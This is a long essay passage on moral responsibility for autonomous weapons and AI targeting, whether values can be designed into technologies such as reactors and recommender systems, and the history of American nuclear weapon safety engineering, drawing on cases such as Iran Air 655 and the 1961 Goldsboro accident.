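Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. An army could still choose an officer to blame, but Sparrow thinks it would then risk treating the officer unjustly to avoid an injustice to the victims.

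Whether a commander is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does largely depends on whether she needs control over each of its choices or only over the decision to use it. Commanders already answer for soldiers who think for themselves, and Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can solve the problem of responsibility for robots too. A commander who sends an unpredictable weapon into a crowded street does wrong by launching it, whatever it then does. She may not be guilty of a massacre as a human pilot would be, but recklessness is a familiar reason to hold someone responsible for deaths.

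This reply is weaker if she took every reasonable care and the weapon still killed the prisoners. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that would typically cause such accidents. Only testing could show how often a particular weapon would cause an atrocity despite careful use.

An army could also assign responsibility in advance by having a senior officer agree to answer for whatever the weapon does. Punishing her for something she couldn't control would still be somewhat unfair, but less so if she had accepted the role freely, had seen the test results and could have refused to release the weapon. She would also have a strong reason to read the test results closely.

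Sparrow's argument is about machines far more independent than the targeting system, which only makes recommendations. But Sparrow notes that a version of the problem arises whenever a person relies on an AI's information to make a decision, as when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft that software has labelled hostile. The gap in responsibility may then have more to do with organisation than with the nature of machines. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes the excuses each group makes. Designers say they built only an early framework, quality assurance staff say they found that the system met its requirements, managers say they relied on expert advice, and operators say the system acted autonomously. Most of these excuses could also be made after a badly run bridge project, and they would be less convincing if somebody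 had decided beforehand who had to check what.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, when responsibility is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

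Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them stalled the plane by pulling the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane's design made this mistake harder to correct. The control sticks gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing. Once the nose was high enough, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot began lowering the nose. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

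Elish thinks rules encourage this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot seems to have failed. But when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault before the story became widely known. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

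### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Vincennes carried Aegis, an air defence system of radars and computers. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The main official source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

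Aegis tracked the plane accurately, and its designers had never claimed that it could identify types of aircraft. But they had left the crew some awkward tasks. For example, the zone in which the equipment picked up identification signals did not follow the target an operator selected, so he had to move it by hand. Crowe also suggested that the large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

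The crew made two serious mistakes. One man picked up a military signal, possibly from a different aircraft near the airfield, and announced that the plane was an F-14 fighter. Another later reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others supported his report, and the investigators never satisfactorily explained why.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide. The plane was flying straight towards him and had not answered his warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers found it suspicious that the plane was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, although the corridor was 20 miles wide.

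The navy had sent the ship into a crowded gulf with rules stressing that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. It had also briefed crews on the threat from Iranian aircraft. Crowe found that the process for designating targets near civilian traffic needed to be more formal.

Crowe argued that none of the crew's errors was critical. Without the F-14 report, the plane would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Because the faults overlapped, this argument is plausible for any one error, but it is less plausible for all of them together. If the crew had correctly reported that the plane was climbing inside a civilian corridor and sending no military signal, Rogers would have had several reasons to hesitate.

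Crowe had a stake in the outcome he was judging. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* that he had first told the public the airliner was diving and was outside its normal corridor, and the investigation contradicted him on both points. Thompson studied official inquiries and found that they worked best when the investigators were independent as well as knowledgeable.

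Before the report came out, leaks blamed the sailors and cleared Aegis. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, some people in Washington suspected that the leaks were meant to protect a system the navy's carrier groups depended on. That resembles a moral crumple zone, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody was disciplined. A regional commander had issued one mild letter of censure, and the defence secretary withdrew it after Crowe advised against it. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it, and a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) attributed the accident ultimately to the Iran–Iraq war.

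In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) describe four remedies that can follow when somebody has to answer for a failure: correcting it, penalising those responsible, compensating the victims and preventing a repeat. The families of the Flight 655 victims waited until 1996 for a settlement of $61.8 million, according to Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The United States paid it without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. To prevent a repeat, the Pentagon planned better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

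Individuals could still have been responsible. Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", yet its crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. The design was therefore part of what went wrong, and particular people had approved it.

### The integrators, and duties before the harm

In the targeting example, much of the fault lies with the integrators, who set the threshold, connected the map and wrote the procedure. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) observe in a draft of *Integrators at War* that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error". Neither explanation covers the integrators. The developer can say that the model worked as advertised, and the commander can say that she followed the procedure.

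The published version of *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) deals with AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but the integrator's position is much the same in targeting. Integrators have to understand engineers who know little about war and officers who know little about AI. They should join the project before anyone builds the model, so that the developer learns where the army will use it. Afterwards they should train the users, collect feedback and plan for an emergency shutdown. They often lack the power to do this well. Senior users can overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants, and Müller and colleagues warn that these imbalances of power can keep integrators silent about problems they notice. Putting all the blame on integrators would make them another crumple zone, blamed for harm they often had little power to prevent.

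Responsibility can mean blame for a past harm or a duty to prevent a future one. Longo, following earlier philosophers, uses this distinction to sort responsibility gaps. A backward-looking gap exists when nobody deserves the blame for a harm, or when nobody can explain the decision to those affected or to the public. A forward-looking gap exists when nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The army in the example could have closed much of the forward-looking gap before the attack.

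| Role | Contribution to the attack | Likely excuse | Duty the army could have assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model on a rural war | Nobody mentioned cities | State where the data came from and which conditions remain untested |
| Integrators | Connected a monthly map and set the threshold | It was the only map available | Show the map's age beside every score |
| Operator | Passed on the recommendation | There were forty to clear by noon | Hold back any recommendation that there is no time to check |
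| Commander | Attacked without another look | The score was high | Order a new drone pass over any home unless delay would cost lives |

Somebody also has to notice when such duties stop working. Thompson proposes naming particular people to oversee how an organisation is set up and correct its faults, so that if they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame, even when many people caused the accident. These overseers need to be independent and have no competing task, unlike the agency that regulated offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon, which also had the job of promoting it. Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more, and that the overseers may need overseers of their own. His answer is to give each body a narrow task that doesn't duplicate anyone else's.

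Explicit governance can therefore assign duties in advance and make some later blame fairer. Integrators who were supposed to show the map's age and did not would have little excuse. But governance can't guarantee that someone will deserve blame for every death. If everyone did their duty and a family moved into a building just after the last drone pass, there might be nobody to blame, though the army would still owe the survivors an explanation and probably compensation. People also need the time and authority to carry out their duties. An operator who must check forty buildings properly before noon, and has no authority to extend the deadline, has been set up to take the blame for a mistake.

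## Can moral values be built into a technology?

An army can order its integrators to show a map's age beside every score. It could also have the software withhold a building's score when the map is more than a day old. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether this restriction would build a moral value into the software or only give careful people a better tool.

### The neutral tool

According to the neutrality thesis, tools are neither good nor bad, and only the people who use them are. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended a version of it under the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. A careful defender claims that only people can hold values, while accepting that guns make killing easier and that gunsmiths have motives. The same satellite image can guide an ambulance or a missile to a house. If every possible use put a value into an object, almost every object would contain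 almost every value, and saying that an object contained a particular value would tell us little about it. The thesis also has a moral purpose, because people who blame a machine may stop looking for whoever chose it.

Any theory of values in technology must account for these points. But the thesis barely covers designers, who decide which uses will be easy and which nearly impossible.

### The Long Island bridges

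The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that designers can build power over other people into ordinary objects. His best-known example was some 200 low overpasses on the Long Island parkways that Robert Moses began building in the 1920s. Winner wrote that Moses, the official behind many of New York's roads and parks, had the overpasses built too low for buses to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, away from Jones Beach.

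*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled measuring a bridge with a yardstick and finding eleven feet of clearance at the kerb where he expected fourteen. Joerges objects that American parkways banned buses and lorries anyway, that people could reach the beaches by other roads, and that higher bridges would have cost much more. According to City Journal, a bus company published a timetable in 1937 of daily trips from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach.

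Later measurements support part of Caro's story. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that the Southern State bridges were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average clearance on the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, about nine feet. Moses also blocked a railway branch to the beach.

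The bridges are low, and the motive is plausible but unproven, since the evidence for it is what one engineer remembered decades later. The bus ban weakens the story less than Joerges suggests, because a later official could have lifted the ban easily but would have had to rebuild the bridges. Still, scholars have been careless with the example. Umbrello (2022), in *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design*, retells it as established fact. Even Winner puts the bridges over the wrong road, the Long Island Expressway, in *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*, the preface to a later edition of his book.

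Winner also argued, independently of the Moses case, that some technologies require or favour a particular political order, whatever their designers want. Joerges summarises him as saying that a society can't have nuclear plants and stay democratic. Taken strictly, this is false, because France and Sweden have run reactors for decades while holding free elections. A more reasonable claim is that reactors favour guards, secrecy and central control. Winner's essay is still influential, and Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) use it to analyse social media algorithms as well as the bridges.

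### Intended, embodied and realised values

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel accepts part of both sides' views and distinguishes three kinds of value. *Intended* values are the ones designers aim at, and *realised* values are the ones a technology serves in use. *Embodied* values are the ones that designers intended and that the technology serves when people use it properly.

Van de Poel doesn't think a designer's intentions are enough to show that a value is built into a technology, because a designer can mean well and build something useless. Results aren't enough either. One fatal crash doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the driver may have misused it or the circumstances may have been very unusual. An army would also like to judge a weapon before using it, when there are no results yet.

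In the exact version, which van de Poel developed with Peter Kroes, a technology embodies a value if:

1. its designers designed it for that value, and
2. its use is conducive to that value in appropriate circumstances.

The technology must also serve the value *because* of how they designed it, so a lucky side effect doesn't count.

| Technology and value | Designed for it? | Conducive to it? | Embodied? |
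|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike, safety from floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Badly designed pacemaker, well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Bread knife, killing | No | It can be | No |
| Recommender system that creates echo chambers, untruth | No | Yes | No |

Van de Poel uses the bread knife to concede a point to the neutrality thesis. People use an object properly when they follow the plan that comes with it, and the plan for a bread knife doesn't include murder. But users can change the plan. On this view, soldiers who fit grenades to a hobby drone and teach other units to do the same have redesigned the drone, even if they don't alter its parts, so two identical drones can embody different values.

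The recommender system case is harder to accept, because the system does the same damage whether or not anyone meant it to. Similarly, the Long Island bridges embody exclusion if Shapiro remembered correctly, but not if Moses only wanted cheap, pretty bridges that suited the landscape, even though they block buses either way. Van de Poel replies that once a harm keeps happening, the designers' lack of intent is no longer an adequate excuse. He says they then have a duty to redesign the technology, and until they do, it fails to embody a value that it should. This answers most of the practical worry, provided someone records the harm and tells the designers.

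According to *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024), building a value into a technology only makes people more likely to realise that value in use. They can still misuse the technology or meet conditions that nobody foresaw.

### Systems that learn

The account also covers AI systems, which add adaptive software and coded rules to the usual artefacts, people and institutions. Van de Poel calls the software *artificial agents* and the rules *technical norms*. An army needs technical norms as well as institutions because officers can follow a standing order as written, but somebody has to translate it into code before software can apply it.

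Each of these components relates to values differently. Institutions and technical norms can embody a value much as a dike can. A traffic rule embodies safety if its authors wrote it to make the roads safer and it does so when everyone follows it. People hold values but don't embody them, because people aren't designed. Artificial agents are designed, so they can embody values, but van de Poel thinks they can't embed values in anything else because they have no intentions.

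Hardly anyone designs a whole socio-technical system from scratch, so van de Poel relaxes the test for systems. A system embodies a value if it serves that value because of components that people designed to serve it. The other components don't have to be designed for that value, and some of the staff can be indifferent to it. The targeting system could embody the protection of civilians even with the same scoring model, if a technical norm kept every home off the list until it had been observed by drone that day, and a standing order guaranteed that a drone would be available. Van de Poel thinks that institutions are often a good place to start, and that designers of ethical AI pay too much attention to the agents and too little to the norms around them.

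An artificial agent can also lose a value that its designers gave it. Van de Poel says an agent *disembodies* a value when it adapts so far that it no longer serves that value in normal circumstances. Suppose the army lets the scoring model keep learning and counts every approved recommendation as a correct identification. Operators with forty recommendations to clear by noon will approve nearly all of them. The model will gradually become more confident about crowded houses without anyone deciding to relax its standards, and its original test results will no longer describe how it behaves.

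To prevent this, designers can restrict what an agent may learn or make some technical norms impossible for it to change. They can also monitor its results and redesign it when necessary. Van de Poel sees a paradox here, because a system that runs itself seems to need less supervision, yet people have to keep supervising it for its values to last. Fixed norms also have a drawback, because they stay in force when circumstances change. For example, the drone rule would do little good in a week of thick cloud.

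### Are the values in the technology at all?

Scholars use the term *co-production* for the way technology and society continually shape each other. Some conclude that nobody can embed a value in an AI system. They argue that values are what people consider important, and people keep reinterpreting them, whereas code is a string of ones and zeros. In their view, people attribute values to a system because of what it does in a particular society.

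Their best example is a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering that Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed on a social network. The network showed it to fewer women than men. Its algorithm auctioned each viewer's attention, and advertisers of consumer goods bid heavily for the attention of young women, so it cost more to show them the job advertisement. The difference came from these bids, so a programmer would not have found it by searching the code for prejudice against women.

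The critics' other main case is Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets. Israelis may see it as protecting lives, while people in Gaza may see it as a tool of domination. Suppose Hamas finds a way to get rockets past it. The code has not changed, so the critics ask whether the value of protecting Israelis has left the system and, if so, who removed it.

On van de Poel's account, a system that lets an unusual barrage through once still embodies protection but has failed to realise it, like a good lock that a burglar has picked. If such barrages become normal, the system no longer protects people in the circumstances it has to work in, and it stops embodying the value. This is a large concession, because an enemy can then change what a machine embodies without touching it.

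In practice the two sides are close. Both treat AI as a socio-technical system, and both would have the army look at the operators' quota as well as the code. Umbrello points out that value sensitive design, a method for considering moral values throughout the design process, itself assumes that technology and society shape each other. Van de Poel agrees that the meaning of values is open to argument. Privacy, for instance, can mean keeping data secret, letting people control it, or sharing it only where appropriate, and each meaning would lead to a different health app.

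But Van de Poel and the critics disagree about what a supplier may claim. If a company advertised targeting software that "embodies proportionality", the critics would call this a confusion. Van de Poel could accept the claim in principle, but only if the company specified how and in what conditions the army must use the software, and had evidence that it worked when used that way. The critics' warning is useful because a buyer could easily take the slogan to mean that no further work is needed.

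The critics and van de Poel also define values differently. For the critics a value is whatever people consider important, while for van de Poel it is what they have good reason to consider important. If a government and its voters care little about enemy civilians, van de Poel can still say that their weapons lack a value they ought to have. The critics' definition makes that harder to say, which is a serious weakness when the subject is restraint in war. But van de Poel's definition requires somebody to decide which reasons are good, which is difficult.

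### Choosing a reactor

Civil nuclear reactors are a good test of the account because nearly everyone accepts the values at stake, but engineers can't satisfy them all at once. Behnam Taebi and Jan Leen Kloosterman scored three future designs on four values, and van de Poel, Taebi and de Wildt (2020) reproduce the results in *Engineering and Social Responsibility*. Safety here means protection from accidents, and security means protection from deliberate harm, mainly the spread of nuclear weapons.

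| Reactor | Safety | Security | Sustainability | Economic viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble-bed | ++ | + | − | + |
| Gas-cooled fast | − | − | + | 0 |
| Molten salt | + | − | ++ | − |

The pebble-bed reactor holds its fuel in coated pebbles, and its designers chose the reactor's size and shape so that the core can't get hot enough to melt. Plutonium is also hard to separate from the pebbles, so the reactor is a poor way for a government to get a bomb. By van de Poel's test, it embodies both safety and security, whatever its owner intends. The designers deliberately made one use of the reactor much harder than another. That holds even if, as a defender of neutrality can reply, the pebbles have only physical properties, which people happen to value.

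The gas-cooled fast reactor can turn a form of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly waste into new fuel. The molten salt reactor can use thorium, which is more abundant than uranium, but it needed the most research, so it scored worst on cost.

The best choice depends on how much each value matters. If each plus counts as one point and each minus as minus one, the pebble-bed reactor gets 3, the molten salt reactor 1 and the gas-cooled fast reactor −1. If sustainability counts double, the molten salt reactor wins with 3, the pebble-bed reactor falls to 2 and the gas-cooled fast reactor rises to 0. No measurement can show whether sustainability should count double. The scores are also rough judgements, and the cost scores rest on guesses about future research funding.

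A government could set minimum standards instead of adding up points. Rejecting every design with a minus for security would leave only the pebble-bed reactor, but that is the one design with a minus for sustainability. A government that insisted on both standards would have to reject all three designs. It could then pay for research into a new design, lower a standard, or reconsider how it defines the value behind it. Nuclear engineers face the same problem, and Khalil, Peterson and colleagues (2012) call for a careful evaluation of such trade-offs.

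"Sustainability" in the table mainly means how long the fuel supply will last. In *Sustainability, Ethics and Nuclear Energy*, Kermisch and Taebi (2017) use the word for a set of values that includes safety, security and the state of the environment. By their definition, a double plus for abundant thorium doesn't by itself make a reactor sustainable.

Even safety depends partly on how many reactors are built. If a design has a serious accident once in 10,000 years of operation, 500 such reactors will have one every 20 years on average (10,000 ÷ 500). With 5,000 reactors, the average is one every two years, though each reactor is just as safe. Safer designs also affect where companies build. Van de Poel and colleagues write that engineers moved towards reactors that rely on physical laws, such as gravity, to cool the core mainly to win public acceptance, especially for small plants closer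 to people's homes.

### Leaving the waste to others

The choice of nuclear fuel cycle determines who bears much of the burden. In an *open* cycle, operators use the fuel once and store the waste, which stays radiotoxic for several hundred thousand years. In a *closed* cycle, they reprocess the spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium for reuse. This stretches the uranium supply and removes much of the material that makes the waste dangerous for so long. But workers have to handle highly radioactive fuel, and somebody could steal the separated plutonium or divert it into weapons. A closed cycle therefore shifts some of the risk from future generations to people alive today.

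Future generations don't all have the same interests either. People living two centuries from now may benefit from a cooler climate because their ancestors built reactors instead of coal plants, while people living 100,000 years from now may get little except the waste. Neither group can take part in the decision, so how much their interests count depends on people who won't be there to face the results.

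The values of people alive today also change. Sustainability became a prominent public concern only in the late 1980s, and a new reactor typically takes several decades to go from proposal to operation, so it may open with an earlier generation's priorities built into it. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest modular reactors, whose owners could replace one part without rebuilding the rest, and funding for competing designs, even though that costs more at first. These measures would keep some choices open for later engineers but do nothing about the waste existing reactors have already produced.

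## What happened when safety and control were designed into nuclear weapons?

The designers of the pebble-bed reactor made one use of a machine easy and another hard. American engineers tried to do the same with the nuclear bomb, and partly succeeded. They had decades to work, large budgets and a goal that nobody opposed, since generals also wanted to prevent accidental explosions. No other attempt to build restraint into a weapon is as well documented. Congress asked three physicists to review the arsenal in 1990, and Sandia, the national laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, later produced a candid internal history.

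### Always and never

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call this the *always/never requirement*, and *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, uses nearly the same words. The two demands conflict because any switch that can prevent an accidental explosion can also break and prevent an authorised one. In the late 1950s Sandia wanted to add a switch to missile warheads that would close only when it sensed the forces of flight. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* records that the army resisted because the switch might make the warheads less reliable.

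At first, crews could prevent accidental nuclear explosions by storing the nuclear core separately from the rest of the bomb and inserting it shortly before use, often in flight. Bombers crashed and burned, and sometimes the explosives in a bomb went off, but a bomb without its core could not cause a nuclear explosion.

From the late 1950s, designers sealed the core inside the weapon at the factory. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives their reasons: sealed weapons exposed workers to less radiation, needed less maintenance, were ready for immediate use, and could be carried on missiles, where nobody can insert a core during flight. But the core now sat permanently inside a shell of high explosive, and only switches kept the firing current from reaching the explosive.

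Those switches were easy to trip by accident. Many had a small motor that ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, so a short circuit could arm the bomb. A crew member could also arm it by bumping the control or playing with it out of boredom. In 1962 four bombs came off an aircraft with their switches in the armed position. An investigator took seven months to find the cause, a loose nut that had connected an obsolete heating circuit to the arming line. Stevens (2001), who ran much of the laboratory's safety work, recounts this history in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*.

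### Goldsboro, 24 January 1961

A B-52 bomber was flying over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on airborne alert, a patrol that kept armed aircraft in the sky in case of a Soviet attack. Its right wing failed and the aircraft broke up, killing three of the eight crew and releasing two hydrogen bombs. One landed almost intact by parachute, while the other fell freely and broke apart in a field. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

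In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed what had happened to the bomb with the parachute. The break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. In a declassified memo quoted in Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013), Jones wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

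The official public summary mentioned the parachute and the impact but not the switch. Stevens reprinted it and explained that classification rules kept him from adding to it. The more dramatic popular accounts are therefore closer to the evidence here than the official one, although "one switch" describes only one of the bombs. Both bombs were in the "safe" setting when the flight began to go wrong, but the crash put the second into the "armed" setting, according to a National Security Archive text in History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*. By Jones's reasoning, the bomb under the parachute would have exploded if the crash had put it into the "armed" setting too.

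Some of the safety devices worked by sensing that the bomb was falling as it would in an attack. They could not detect whether anybody meant to drop it. A bomb can also fall from an aircraft that is breaking up, and *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) concludes that an accident can mimic intended flight.

Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have made the bombs safer in the crash. The kit was available, but the air force hadn't yet installed it, and Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether such kits were ever installed.

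The airborne alerts continued for another seven years. In 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and the explosives in two of the bomber's bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In January 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland with four bombs aboard. The government cancelled the alerts the next day, and this probably improved safety more that year than any device did.

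### How safe is safe enough?

An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major earthquakes. It proposed a limit of one chance in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s several agencies were using different methods, and it was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or one year or a lifetime. Some calculations also included the low chance of a crash, so a bomb that was vulnerable in a crash could pass because careful pilots made crashes unlikely.

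In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the bomb-makers, set a common standard. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces the text. Before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling
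- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash

Under a companion rule, if something such as a bullet sets off the high explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. These limits are still in force.

The limits apply to each weapon, so the total risk depends on how many weapons a country keeps, as it does with reactors. If 20,000 weapons each just met the lifetime limit, the chance that at least one would explode in normal handling would be about one in 50,000 (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). The physicists who reviewed the arsenal for Congress wrote that there was nothing magic about such numbers and no clear answer to how safe is safe enough. Walske had decided how safe was safe enough on behalf of the people living near air bases, and had expressed his decision as numerical limits that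 engineers could design to.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia set up a safety department in 1968, and its engineers began burning and crushing weapon parts. They found that melted circuit boards made new connections and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. Earlier designers had assumed, without testing, that heat would open soldered joints and that a short circuit would make a bomb harmless. The engineers kept the charred hardware in what they called the burned-board room and showed it to visitors.

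There were too many possible accidents to plan for each one. By about 1972 the engineers had worked out a design, based on three principles, that should stay safe even in accidents nobody had imagined.

*Isolation* means keeping stray energy away from the parts that can set off the weapon. A barrier encloses them and blocks electricity from lightning, damaged wiring or the aircraft.

*Incompatibility* means that the signal for opening the barrier is unlike anything an accident could produce. The barrier needs a gate for the weapon to work, and a switch called a strong link keeps that gate shut. The strong link opens the gate only when it receives a particular complex pattern of pulses, and it locks if it receives a wrong one. The weapon doesn't store the correct pattern, which indicates human intent, so a person has to supply it.

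*Inoperability* means that the weapon stops working before its protection fails. Any barrier will melt in a hot enough fire, so the designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon can't work without and that fails at a lower temperature than the barrier. Wolfgang compares it to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube melts and releases the water long before the steel head softens.

The designers also use several layers of protection and try to make their failures independent. If two layers each fail in one accident in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A shared weakness makes this calculation invalid. If one crash in 10,000 crushes both layers at once, the failure rate is at least a hundred times the weapon's limit, however well each layer does in separate tests. Sagan found such weaknesses in the backups of the nuclear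 forces. To avoid them, Sandia can use different materials, kinds of energy and design teams.

### Three million tests

Suppose a safety system fails in a fraction *p* of accidents. The chance that it survives *n* accidents in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need a run of successes so long that a system with that failure rate would manage it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

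(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests for 50% confidence | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 700 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 700,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 700 million | about 3 billion |

A single failure would further increase the number of tests required. Each test would also destroy the hardware, and the results would apply to only one kind of accident, so three million fire tests would reveal little about the risk from lightning.

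Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the same arithmetic, 32 similar tests without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 9 per cent. The accidents are weaker evidence than that, because some involved early bombs without their cores.

Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, acknowledges that Sandia's engineers "assert" that a weapon meets the limits, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. This evidence is stronger than "assert" may suggest, because a metal's melting point is the same in every fire, including fires that no one has thought of. The weak points are the assumption that the layers fail independently and the possibility that the analysts have overlooked something.

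In the late 1980s, faster computers let weapon designers simulate an explosion in three dimensions instead of two. They found that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was higher than they had believed for some warheads. The physicists told Congress that nobody could confirm odds of one in a million for every contingency. They recommended finding and removing the largest dangers, with "red teams" of outsiders to challenge each design. They also thought the burden of proof should fall on whoever said a weapon was safe.

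### Locks against people

A strong link can block lightning, but a crew that knows the correct signal could still use the weapon without orders. *Permissive action links* are coded locks meant to prevent this. The crew can't arm the weapon without a code, which they receive only with proper authorisation. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, where other countries' soldiers might get hold of a weapon.

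Sandia kept these locks separate from the safety devices, partly because the two need to release at different times. A lock should release as soon as the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should block the current until the attack is irrevocable.

The difference caused trouble with the first bomb to have the new safety design. NATO's ageing F-4 aircraft lacked the equipment to send the special signal in flight. The ground crew could have sent it just before take-off, but the air force was in a hurry and chose to use a bypass switch that the designers had put on the bomb's case. According to Stevens, the bombs then stood on alert with one of their two main safety features disabled.

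The navy had a different arrangement for its missile submarines. The order to launch came from outside the submarine, but as late as 1990 the crew didn't need a code from outside to launch. Preventing an unauthorized launch depended on procedures and the people aboard. The physicists were impressed by the navy's care but thought the government should consider whether to keep this arrangement.

### Eighteen years

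From the early 1970s, the new safety design could have gone into existing weapons. In September 1973 Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development, and by the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed refitting them.

Peurifoy first met resistance within his own laboratory, Sandia. At a management meeting in February 1974, two vice presidents argued that a refit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. In November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in a letter to the general in charge of the government's weapons programme. Fowler recommended refitting, retiring or replacing eleven types of weapon over ten years, and in the meantime keeping them on alert only where national security absolutely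 required it.

Officials responded by asking for studies. Sandia showed them the burned boards, and two of the most senior officials were furious. Over the next fifteen years the engineers gave the briefing to some 5,000 people. Bombs built from 1977 used the new design, but the government didn't start modifying old ones until 1984, a delay that a presidential task group called distressing. At the beginning of 1990 only 52 per cent of the arsenal had the new design.

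The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers that stood beside runways, ready to take off. A fire during an engine drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. In 1988 a review panel under Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, used the missile as an example of how badly the government was managing safety. Little happened until April 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary. Moe then had the chance to brief two cabinet secretaries and wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to approve the trip.

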